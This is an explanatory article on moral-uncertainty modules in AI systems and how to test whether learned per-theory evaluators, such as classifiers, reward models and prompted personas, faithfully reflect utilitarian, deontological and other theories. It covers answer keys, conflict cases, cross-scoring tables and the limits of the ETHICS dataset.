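# Faithfulness of learned evaluators to the moral theories they represent

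## Moral-uncertainty modules and the evaluators inside them

A moral-uncertainty module is the part of an AI system that scores options under several moral theories and combines the scores, weighting each theory by how plausible the system's designer finds it. The module contains one evaluator per theory. A programmer can write the evaluators by hand for a toy environment, but a system that deals with situations described in ordinary language generally needs learned evaluators, which usually come from a language model. A learned evaluator is faithful if its scores match what its assigned theory implies. It can fail, for example, by repeating the language model's moral leanings regardless of its assigned theory.

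### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about moral matters, which can remain even when a person knows all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all of this and still be unsure whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

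Three families of moral theory, each with many rival versions, come up most often in work on AI. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most for well-being, counting everyone's equally. Deontologists judge acts by rules, such as a duty to keep promises or a prohibition on killing, even where breaking the rule would do more good. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of language models, describes virtue ethics as emphasizing the agent's character, so that an act is right if it fits the virtues. A utilitarian might lie to save a life, whereas a strict deontologist might tell the truth and accept the death.

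Philosophers use two quantities to reason about such disagreements. The first, credence, is someone's degree of belief in a moral theory, from 0 to 1, and their credences in all the theories being considered add up to 1. The designer of an AI system has to supply these credences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which trains simple software agents to act under such uncertainty, suggests that designers could use their own beliefs or survey the people affected. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats a credence as the share of a population that supports the theory.

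Choiceworthiness is how good or right an option is according to one theory. It may be a number or only a rank, and some theories don't readily yield numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy its central principle and those that violate it, so it doesn't support the claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. A designer who wants a number from a Kantian evaluator therefore has to add something to the theory.

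The philosophers Weatherson, Harman and Hedden deny that moral uncertainty should affect what an agent does. They hold that what one ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on one's beliefs about them. A designer who agrees with them might still want a moral-uncertainty module for a political reason, namely that the people the system serves disagree about morality and the designer does not want to impose one view on all of them.

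### Combining the scores

The simplest rule for combining the scores is the credence-weighted sum. For each option, the module multiplies each theory's choiceworthiness score by the credence in that theory and adds the results:

V(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

Here C₁ is the credence in theory 1, and W₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to theory 1. The module picks the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, by analogy with the standard rule for decisions under ordinary uncertainty.

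In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Ecoffet and Lehman use a simple scoring for such cases, in which utilitarianism subtracts a point for every person harmed and deontology subtracts points only for harm that the agent causes. The credences in the table and the choice of five people are illustrative.

| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.6) | Deontology (credence 0.4) | Credence-weighted sum |
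|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3 |

The module diverts the trolley, as it would for any credence in utilitarianism above 0.2. At a credence of 0.2, the five lives weigh as much as the one harm on which both theories agree.

The result depends on the scores as much as on the credences, so an evaluator that produces bad scores can distort a decision as badly as a bad set of credences can. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that must choose between two burning rooms. They give utilitarianism a credence of 0.99 and scores of −1 for the left room and −2 for the right. Deontology has a credence of 0.01 and scores of −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the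 robot goes right, even though utilitarianism has nearly all of the credence and favors the left. Whether designers can avoid this by rescaling the scores is disputed.

The other common model is the moral parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that an agent act as if each theory sent delegates to an assembly in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trading votes across issues and looking for compromises, and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. With the illustrative credences above and no bargain, diverting the trolley would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. The larger theory's delegates cannot be sure of winning, so they have a reason to negotiate. A parliament also needs some way to work out what each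 theory's delegates want.

### Where the scores come from

Much of the theoretical work leaves open how to obtain each theory's evaluations. Szabo, Such and colleagues take no position on this, and Szabo and Modgil set the question aside.

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores themselves, fixing in advance the reward that each theory gives to every outcome. Their agents moved around small grids that reproduced versions of the trolley problem. In one version the agent can also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. Deontology scores pushing him at −4, diverting the trolley towards two people at −1 and doing nothing at 0; utilitarianism scores pushing at −1, diverting at −2 and doing nothing at minus the number of people on the main track. The agents learned how to act on these rewards, but they did not learn what the theories value. A reader may object that −4 is the wrong figure,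 or that this is a crude version of deontology, but can see the numbers and change them. Because the scores are set by hand, the evaluator cannot depart from the ones Ecoffet and Lehman meant it to give.

This works because the grid contains only a few kinds of event. In a hospital or a household, nobody can list the outcomes beforehand, and Ecoffet and Lehman say in their discussion that real applications would need classifiers able to recognise bodily harm, emotional responses and violations of laws or social norms. That is a fairly modest use of machine learning, because the classifier identifies what happened and a human-written rule can still set how much it matters to each theory. In a per-theory evaluator, the learned model also makes the moral judgement.

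Such evaluators come in three kinds.

- A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into categories. A deontological classifier might read a description of an act and return "permissible" or "impermissible", with a probability. The probability expresses how well the label fits, and it is not a measure of how wrong the act is, although a module may be tempted to use it as one.
- A reward model is a model trained to give a number to an answer or an action. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which someone has marked the better of two options, and it learns to give the better one the higher number. For a per-theory version, the comparisons have to follow one theory. The scale of the numbers is largely arbitrary.
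- A prompted persona is a general language model with an instruction to judge as a certain theory would. It needs no further training. The instructions in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) show what the wording can look like: for deontology, whether a set of rules requires, permits or forbids the narrator's behaviour; for utilitarianism, whether the behaviour brings the greatest total benefit to the greatest number.

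All three kinds usually start from a base model, a language model that developers have already trained on a very large body of text and often trained further to follow instructions. Training a new model from scratch for each moral theory would cost far too much, and there is not enough text written strictly from within any one theory to do it. It is much cheaper to adapt one base model several times, or to leave it unchanged and vary the prompt. Work on related tasks takes the same approach. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mainly uses one model, Llama 3 8B, and one of its datasets pairs 31,000 scenarios with moral perspectives, giving about 218,000 pairs.

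When asked whether an act is wrong, without mention of any theory, a base model tends to give some verdicts more than others because of the text it learned from and the later training that made it a helpful and harmless assistant. Its verdicts in the absence of a theory are its base disposition. Contamination is the influence of the base disposition on an evaluator that should be following a theory.

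### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which an evaluator's scores match what its assigned theory implies. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) similarly counts a model as steerable if its response "faithfully reflects" the perspective it is given. On that account, a hard moral question may have only one correct answer once the ethical framework is fixed.

An evaluator's output can change with the theory it is given without becoming more faithful to that theory. An instruction to judge as a Kantian, for example, might make a model's answers sterner without bringing them any closer to Kant's theory. In their survey of methods for representing human disagreement, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore ask for agreement with independent evidence. They compare the model's distance from its target before and after the instruction,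 and count only movement towards the target. Their targets are mostly survey responses from real populations. For a moral theory, the equivalent is an answer key that lists the verdicts a stated version of the theory implies for a set of cases. Somebody has to work out those verdicts without consulting the evaluator.

Faithfulness does not depend on whether the theory is true. A designer who divides credence between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing knows that at least one of them is false, but still wants an accurate account of both. The designer's doubts about a theory belong in its credence. If the designer also adjusted the evaluator's verdicts to match their own moral views, the module would count those doubts twice.

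Agreement with common-sense morality is also a poor guide to faithfulness. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version with the large man, utilitarianism favours pushing him whenever more than one person is on the main track, which many people find repugnant. A "utilitarian" evaluator that rates pushing as the worse choice may seem more sensible to a reviewer, but it is unfaithful to the theory as Ecoffet and Lehman wrote it. This mistake is especially easy to make with language models, because developers train them to give answers that people find acceptable.

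Research on language models also uses "faithful" in a different sense, for an explanation that describes the computation that produced the answer. An evaluator can give the right verdicts for its theory but attach an explanation unrelated to how it reached them. It can also write fluent Kantian prose and end with a verdict that Kant's theory does not support. Wu and Bodhwani make a related distinction between behavioural and explanatory fidelity, since a model can match how often people give an answer without recovering their reasons for giving it.

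### When the evaluators share a base model

The theory in an evaluator's name is weak evidence of what the evaluator computes. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tried to get three open-weight language models to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian, using either a written instruction or a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed quantity added to a model's internal activations while it writes. They built each vector from the difference between the model's activations under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply the theory. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

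The written instructions separated the theories clearly, raising one score and lowering the other, but the steering vectors did not. On dilemmas that Xu and Sun had kept aside for testing, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed in their effect on either score by at most a few hundredths of a point, and some pairs of answers were identical. Each vector mostly contained a general request to apply some ethical framework. A steering vector is not one of the three kinds of evaluator, and a prompted persona is closer to the written instructions, which worked. However, the scores measured only the reasoning in the answers, not whether they reached the theory's verdict, so the experiment does not show whether the verdicts followed the theory too.

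Some researchers already take precautions against the base disposition. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used a model with only light safety training to produce training examples that follow particular ethical outlooks, because strong safety training might bias the responses. This choice was based on a judgement made in advance, not on a measurement.

A parliament might not escape the problem. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of identical agents, after discussing moral cases for six rounds, were more willing to approve violations of moral norms than the same model on its own. Those agents did not represent rival theories, so the finding does not apply directly to a parliament. But it suggests that discussion between copies of one model can itself shift their moral judgments, whereas the designer of a parliament would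 want it to produce a compromise.

The difficulty with the credence-weighted sum is easy to see in the extreme case. Suppose the base model has a strong disposition against causing harm and would score diverting the trolley at −4 and doing nothing at −1. If both evaluators simply return these scores, the sums are also −4 and −1, and the module chooses to do nothing. This happens whether the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6 or 0.95, because a weighted average of two equal numbers is the same number whatever the weights. Real evaluators are more likely to repeat the base model only in part. The credences then keep some of their influence, but each theory's effective weight is smaller than its stated credence, and the base model's disposition has a weight that the designer never assigned. The stated credences therefore don't describe how the system decides.

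## Fixing what each theory requires and choosing cases that tell theories apart

An answer key lists what a theory implies for a set of cases. To write one, the designer chooses a version of the theory and a form of verdict, states the facts of each case, has specialists give the verdicts, and keeps the cases they agree on. The choice of cases also matters, because an evaluator can match a sound key on most everyday cases without following the theory.

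In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard. They object that reasonable people disagree about morality, so there is often no single correct answer to compare with. This is a good objection to an answer key for morality itself, but it has much less force against a key for one theory. Such a key records what, say, Bentham's utilitarianism implies about a case, and someone who thinks Bentham was wrong can still write it.

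### Choosing a version of the theory

"Utilitarianism" and "deontology" are too vague to write an answer key for, since each name covers theories that disagree. Under Bentham's act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain for everyone concerned. Rule utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, judges an act by the code of rules that would produce the most pleasure if nearly everyone accepted it. If breaking a promise would produce slightly more pleasure than keeping it, act utilitarianism requires breaking it. Rule utilitarianism probably forbids this, because people could hardly rely on promises under a code that allowed it.

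Utilitarianism's requirements also depend on its account of well-being. Bentham's version implies that we ought to lobotomise people if this would maximise pleasure by freeing them from intellectual discontent. Mill held that intellectual pleasures are of a higher kind than bodily ones, so his version need not imply this.

Deontologists also disagree with one another. On a strict reading of Kant, lying is wrong even when it would save a life. W. D. Ross held that people have several duties, including duties to keep promises and to prevent harm, and that none of them always overrides the others, so his theory can permit the lie. A single "deontological" answer key would have to include only one of these answers or be inconsistent.

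The designer should use the same version of a theory in the answer key and in the evaluator's instructions or training labels. Otherwise, an evaluator that correctly applies rule utilitarianism will look unfaithful if the key is based on act utilitarianism.

*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) provides an answer key for dilemmas under virtue, consequentialist and deontological policies, each written at three levels of abstraction. One case is the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford and that would save his wife. GPT-4 matched the key every time under the virtue and consequentialist policies, whereas GPT-3 matched it about 56 per cent of the time under the virtue policies and 64 per cent under the consequentialist ones. Another of the five models ranged from 50 to 100 per cent under both kinds of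 policy, depending on the level of abstraction, so results can depend heavily on how much detail is used to state a theory. GPT-4's perfect score is harder to interpret because the Heinz dilemma is decades old and widely discussed, and the model may have seen the standard answers in training.

### Choosing the form of the verdict

A verdict can be a label (permissible or impermissible), a ranking of the options, or a cardinal score, which is a number whose size carries meaning. The form should match what the module uses. A parliament whose delegates only vote may need just a ranking, but a credence-weighted sum needs cardinal scores, which can't be checked against an answer key of labels or ranks.

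Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problem with the large man shows that an evaluator can rank options correctly and still lead to a different decision. Their deontological scores are −4 for pushing the man, −1 for diverting the trolley towards two people and 0 for doing nothing. With five people on the main track, their utilitarian scores for the same options are −1, −2 and −5. At illustrative credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the weighted sums are −2.2, −1.6 and −3, so the module diverts the trolley. If a learned deontological evaluator instead returned −400, −100 and 0, it would rank the options the same way and get full marks on a test of rankings. But the sums would become −160.6, −41.2 and −3, and the module would do nothing.

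A designer who needs a cardinal key must specify a scale as well as an order, and should record any scale the theory does not supply.

Act utilitarianism normally permits only the best option, while many other theories permit several. The answer key should give a verdict on every option, because asking for a single option forces a choice that some theories leave open. Success with one form of verdict also may not carry over to another. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research in the field, describes models that do well when asked to agree or disagree with a moral statement but often struggle to choose between two statements.

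### Stating the facts

Utilitarian verdicts depend on forecasts. In one published dilemma, a doctor in a war-torn country has enough medicine for either a young child or an elderly person. The child has a longer life ahead, but the elderly person may have more family depending on them. Two utilitarians could give opposite verdicts because they make different guesses about the family. If an evaluator disagrees with the answer key, the designer cannot tell whether it applied the wrong theory or made the wrong forecast.

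The remedy is to state in the case whatever facts the theory needs. The case might say that the child would live another sixty happy years, that the elderly person would live two, and that neither death would affect anyone else. Deontological keys need different facts, such as who made a promise, who consented, and whether a harm is the means to a good result or only a side effect. Some published vignettes already state whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

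An evaluator may still reason as though a stipulation were false. A simple check is to ask it, in a separate question, how many people each option would harm. If it gets the number wrong, its verdict is little evidence of whether it follows its theory. In actual use, an evaluator has to make its own forecasts, and the designer should test those separately.

### Having specialists give the verdicts

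The people who write the verdicts should know the chosen version of the theory well. They should work separately, without seeing the evaluator's output, and apply the theory whether or not they accept it.

In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), members of the public compared answers to moral problems and rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. The philosophers were giving their own views on what someone should do, so the result does not show that an untrained person could replace a specialist in working out what Kant's theory implies.

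Crowdworkers may also use language models to produce their answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which as much as 45 per cent of survey submissions were produced with such help. If the people writing a key consult a language model, its moral leanings enter the key, and an evaluator built on a similar model will then agree with the key for the wrong reason. The same thing happens if a model drafts the verdicts and the specialists merely approve them.

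After the specialists give their verdicts, the designer keeps the cases on which they agree and reports how many were left out. Suppose three specialists agree on 110 of 150 draft cases. Those 110 are probably easier than average, so an evaluator's score on them will tend to overstate its faithfulness to the theory.

A critic may reply that such disagreement is normal because moral theories are often indeterminate. Ross's theory has no formula for weighing one duty against another. Kant's test depends on how one describes the principle behind an act, and people can describe it in several ways. If a theory implies nothing definite about a case, an evaluator's verdict on that case can be neither faithful nor unfaithful to the theory.

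A moral theory may leave some cases open, and the answer key should reflect this. Where specialists agree that the theory leaves a case open, they can enter "indeterminate" as the verdict, and an evaluator that gives a confident answer there is unfaithful. Where they disagree about whether the case is open, the designer has no standard to test against and should make no claim about faithfulness. How much this limits the test depends on the theory and on the cases the evaluator will be used for. Bentham's theory leaves little open once the facts are fixed. With Ross's theory, the cases specialists agree on might be a small and untypical part of the evaluator's work, and a high score on them would then be weak grounds for trusting it elsewhere.

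### Theories that agree for different reasons

Even a complete and undisputed answer key has a limit, because of a procedure philosophers call consequentializing. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome, by some ranking of outcomes. Utilitarianism is one version, which ranks outcomes by pleasure and pain, but many other rankings are possible. Consequentializing a rival theory means finding a ranking that makes act-consequentialism give the same verdicts as the rival.

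The book chapter *Going Algorithmic* traces the recipe to James Dreier, who described it in 1993. The recipe is to count whatever the rival theory treats as relevant about an act among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the fact that someone has broken a promise counts as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the procedure works for any plausible theory.

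Consequentializing a deontological theory usually takes a second step, which is to let the ranking of outcomes vary with the agent. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so a simple ranking favours breaking his, but most deontologists say that he should keep it. If the ranking varies with the agent, the worst outcome from Abe's position is the one in which he breaks his promise, and from Bert's it is the one in which Bert does. An absolute ban also needs an infinite penalty for outcomes in which the agent violates it.

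The procedure also works in reverse. On one interpretation of Kant's theory, an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. Adding the assumption that an act shows this respect if and only if it maximises pleasure produces a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts.

Campbell Brown argues that the procedure cannot reproduce a theory on which an agent sometimes has no permissible option, because a ranking of the available outcomes always ranks at least one of them highest. Dreier answers that a theory with such verdicts is implausible.

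Where the procedure works, a theory and its consequentialist counterpart agree about every possible case, so no set of cases can separate them by verdicts alone. A designer can still tell a Kantian evaluator from a Benthamite one, because the consequentialist version of Kant's theory gives Kant's verdicts rather than Bentham's. But "consequentialism" is useless as the name of an assigned theory, because nearly any set of verdicts could count as faithful to some version of it.

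For a module that uses only verdicts of permissible and impermissible, the difference in reasons has no effect on what it does. It begins to matter in other designs:

- In a credence-weighted sum, two theories can permit the same acts but differ on how bad the forbidden ones are. An infinite penalty is the extreme case, since any credence above zero would let it swamp every other theory.
- In a moral parliament, delegates have to decide what to trade away, and that depends on what their theory treats as important.
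- If the system explains its decisions, an evaluator that reaches Kant's verdict by adding up consequences will misreport Kant's reasons.

A practical worry with learned evaluators is that two different rules may agree on all 100 cases in a test and disagree on the next. Evidence about an evaluator's reasons, such as experts' grades of those reasons against a rubric, can help tell such rules apart.

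Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological scores involve a kind of consequentializing, since they turn a prohibition on causing harm into a number attached to an outcome. The *Consequentializing* entry describes philosophers who do this for purely practical reasons, to apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. They accept that the numbers may misrepresent why the theory forbids an act, as long as they match what it forbids. A designer who needs numbers can reasonably do the same.

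### Why ordinary cases mislead

Most moral theories agree that it is wrong to steal from a friend for fun. They agree about many other ordinary cases too, so such cases cannot show which theory an evaluator is applying. Even test items written for a particular theory can have this flaw. For example, *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) points out that the ability to obey a rule is compatible with every theory named in the widely used ETHICS benchmark.

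A good overall score can be misleading. For example, a designer might score two evaluators against a utilitarian key with 200 cases. Utilitarianism implies the same verdict as common-sense morality in 180 ordinary cases and a different verdict in the other 20, the conflict cases. One evaluator is an impostor, labelled utilitarian but giving common-sense verdicts. The other applies utilitarianism but gets 15 per cent of each kind of case wrong.

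| Evaluator (illustrative figures) | Ordinary cases matched | Conflict cases matched | All cases matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense impostor | 171 of 180 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| Noisy but faithful evaluator | 153 of 180 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The impostor is the better utilitarian by overall score. With these accuracies, it stays ahead until conflict cases make up more than about 13 per cent of the test. Adding more ordinary cases makes the comparison look more precise without making it more informative. The designer should report results on conflict cases separately and include a fair number of them. Twenty are enough to expose this impostor, but the faithful evaluator's 85 per cent accuracy on them would still have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with under 4 for 100 cases.

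Philosophers have long collected conflict cases, usually as objections to utilitarianism. Many concern restrictions, which are prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Examples include Abe's promise and the prohibition on killing one innocent person to save several. Others concern options, which are permissions not to do the most good. The *Consequentializing* entry describes someone in moderate pain who owns two painkillers and needs both because they have built up a tolerance. Two strangers in similar pain need only one each. Utilitarianism requires giving the painkillers away, but common-sense morality permits keeping them.

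A test needs both cases about restrictions and cases about options. In cases about restrictions, utilitarianism permits or requires an act that the rival theory forbids. If a test had only these cases, an evaluator that called every act impermissible would match the rival's answer key perfectly. In cases about options, utilitarianism forbids an act that the rival permits. The designer should include roughly equal numbers of each and vary which of the available acts is described first.

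Deontological evaluators need their own conflict cases. A language model that generally judges causing harm to be wrong may agree with a deontological answer key in most trolley problems without applying Kant's theory. Cases where a strict Kantian disagrees with most people, such as lying to save a life, are a better test of a Kantian evaluator.

### The cross-scoring table

A cross-scoring table scores every evaluator against every theory's key. Scoring each evaluator only against its own theory's key would not show how closely it matches the other theories. The illustration below uses 100 cases, each with two possible verdicts, chosen so that the utilitarian and deontological keys disagree on every case.

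| Evaluator (illustrative figures) | Matches the utilitarian key | Matches the deontological key |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian evaluator | 60 | 40 |
| Deontological evaluator | 10 | 90 |

The assigned theory clearly makes a difference, since the utilitarian evaluator gives the utilitarian verdict in 50 more cases than the deontological evaluator does. But the utilitarian evaluator also gives the deontological verdict in 40 cases where utilitarianism implies the opposite. Its 60 matches with the utilitarian key are a poor result, since random guessing would produce about 50.

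The deontological evaluator scores much higher, at 90, but may not be more faithful. If the base model already leans towards deontological verdicts, the evaluator could score 90 while ignoring its instructions. To check, the designer can run the same model on the same cases with no theory named. If this no-theory baseline also gives the utilitarian verdict 10 times, these totals provide no evidence that assigning deontology changed anything. With a simple model of how the assigned theory and the base model's disposition combine, the designer can also use the three counts to estimate how much the base model influences each evaluator's verdicts.

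The logic of the table comes from psychological testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test of a trait should agree with independent measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). Psychologists had often checked only convergent validity.

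One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured traits such as courtesy and honesty through ratings by classmates and through a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The scores depended far more on the method used than on the trait it was meant to measure.

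Campbell and Fiske therefore treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. For per-theory evaluators, the theory is the trait, and the base model is a large part of the method. Two evaluators built from the same base model may agree for the same reason the classmates' ratings did. The answer key is the independent measure, provided nobody used a similar model to write it.

Campbell and Fiske's criteria carry over fairly directly. An evaluator should match its own key well above chance, and better than it matches any other theory's key. It should also agree with its own key more than it agrees with the other evaluators built from the same model. In the illustration, the two evaluators must agree with each other in between 30 and 50 of the 100 cases, depending on how their verdicts overlap, even though the two keys never agree. The utilitarian evaluator's 60 matches with its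 own key exceed that, but not by a comfortable margin. The last criterion, which needs at least three theories, is that the evaluators should resemble one another in the same pattern as the keys. If the keys for act and rule utilitarianism are close together and Kant's is far from both, the evaluators' verdicts should show the same pattern.

They also held that separating trait from method requires more than one trait and more than one method. A designer with the resources should therefore build the same set of evaluators from a second base model, ideally one from another developer. If the utilitarian evaluators from both models match the utilitarian key, and match each other more closely than they match the deontological evaluators built from their own base models, the theory explains much of how they judge. But two developers may train their models on similar text, so agreement between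 the models is not fully independent evidence.

Statisticians have since built more complex models on the same idea. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent paper on the framework, notes that convergence problems and disagreement about how to specify these models have limited their use. For a few evaluators, it is sensible to start by reading the table directly.

### Writing cases without cue words

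An evaluator could do well in a cross-scoring table by reacting to vocabulary. If "steal" or "betray" appears whenever deontology forbids an act, and "save five lives" whenever utilitarianism requires one, an evaluator can match its key by detecting those phrases. MINT Lab's overview describes a benchmark on when to make exceptions to rules, in which models relied heavily on associations with single words. For certain keywords, the correlation was 0.902.

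In the first of two experiments, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues took 12 vignettes from published datasets and collected answers from six language models and from members of the public. The answers listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons and reached a conclusion. 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any question, and four of the six were significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

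The second experiment used 12 new vignettes, which an expert in moral philosophy selected from unpublished narratives that had been rewritten to remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant detail. In one vignette, a girl in a supermarket puts a packet of gum in her pocket, on the second Friday of the month, while other people are buying fresh produce. The word "steal" never appears. The 586 assessors rated three of the six models significantly worse than members of the public at identifying the relevant features. On a log-odds scale, the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 above the human answers in the first experiment to 0.35 below them in the second, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first and about 41 per cent in the second. No model differed significantly from people in how well its answers combined reasons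 into a conclusion.

Cue words may not explain the whole reversal. The new vignettes could not have been in the models' training data, and the second group of assessors was mostly British, while the first was mostly North American. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best human answer to each vignette. Twelve cases is also a small sample.

Newer models seem less affected by irrelevant detail. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues gave eight 2026 models 1,000 vignettes with and without distractions, which included irrelevant details, short emotional stories and unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed the length of the models' lists of relevant features, but the lists' average similarity in meaning stayed between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. Lists for unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that a model that always gave the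 same generic list would get a perfect score. They also favoured vignettes that scored highly on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, so the result is reassuring about distraction but provides little evidence about how models perform without morally loaded words.

Neither study tested evaluators with an assigned theory, but checking whether wording affects their verdicts takes little work. The designer can write each conflict case twice, once in plain language and once with loaded words, and give both versions the same entry in the key. An evaluator whose verdict changes between them is responding to the wording. Added detail needs more care, because a fact can be irrelevant to one theory and relevant to another. A cold hospital room has no bearing on a duty to keep a promise, but it causes a small discomfort, and every discomfort counts in Bentham's theory. The specialists should check the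 added details separately for each theory.

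## Training a classifier or reward model on theory-labelled data

A designer can turn a language model into a per-theory evaluator by training it on cases labelled with the theory's verdicts. The training cases must not appear in the answer key, or the evaluator could pass the test by memorising them. If the labels record something other than what the theory implies, the evaluator will learn to predict that instead. This is a serious problem with ETHICS, the best-known dataset of this kind.

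### How training works

To train a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer to the base model, so that it reads a description of an act and returns a single number, s. The logistic function, σ, turns s into a probability:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the classifier gives probability p to the correct label for a case, its loss on that case is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss over all the labelled cases.

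The training procedure uses the labels but does not refer to the theory itself. Any feature of the text that predicts the labels will reduce the loss, whether it is relevant to the theory or just a word such as "steal". The base model's existing moral tendencies will also reduce the loss wherever they match the labels.

Ordinary cases do little to correct those leanings. A case's influence on s during training is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the base model leans towards common-sense morality and the labels are utilitarian. Before training, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on ordinary cases and 0.05 on conflict cases. Each conflict case then has 19 times as much influence as an ordinary one. If the training set has no conflict cases, the model can reach a very low loss without learning anything about utilitarianism.

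To train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The reward model's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the labelled preference, so training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the loss. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model is not "an absolute measurement device".

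The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how much better an answer is. If nine labellers in ten prefer a, the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they all prefer a, no finite gap fits best, and training can keep widening the gap until the developer stops it. A utilitarian labeller will always prefer saving two people to saving one, and saving a thousand to saving one. Both comparisons get the same label, even though the second difference is far larger.

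Reward models can inherit value biases from their base models, and the preference comparisons used to train them can add more. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on language models' judgements. An evaluator trained on such judgements to represent one moral theory could also pick up the moral leanings of the model that made them.

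### What the ETHICS labels record

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five subsets, to measure how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. The data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

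| Subset | What the workers judged | Agreement needed to keep an example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 27,000 |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 25,000 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits the behaviour described | 3 of 3 workers | 38,000 |
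| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant for the person in it | Majority of 7 workers | 23,000 pairs |
| Common-sense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as they did | 4 of 5 workers, or 95% of votes on posts taken from Reddit | 22,000 |

The utilitarian labels leave out most of utilitarianism. Workers took the viewpoint of a typical American and ranked situations by how pleasant they would be for the person described. In one example, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. Utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone affected, but this comparison includes only the eater.

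RoBERTa-large, one of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on these labels, gave "I won $100,000" a utility of 15.2 and saving a million lives a utility of 9.3. These numbers are ridiculous as utilitarian scores, though not as predictions of how pleasant each day would be for the narrator. Some of the model's other errors were not due to the labelling question, since it also scored winning $101,000 slightly below winning $100,000.

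The deontology subset has a different weakness. In one example, one person asks another to walk the dog, and the possible replies include that the dog has just had a walk and that the neighbours don't walk theirs. A utilitarian could judge these excuses just as well as a Kantian.

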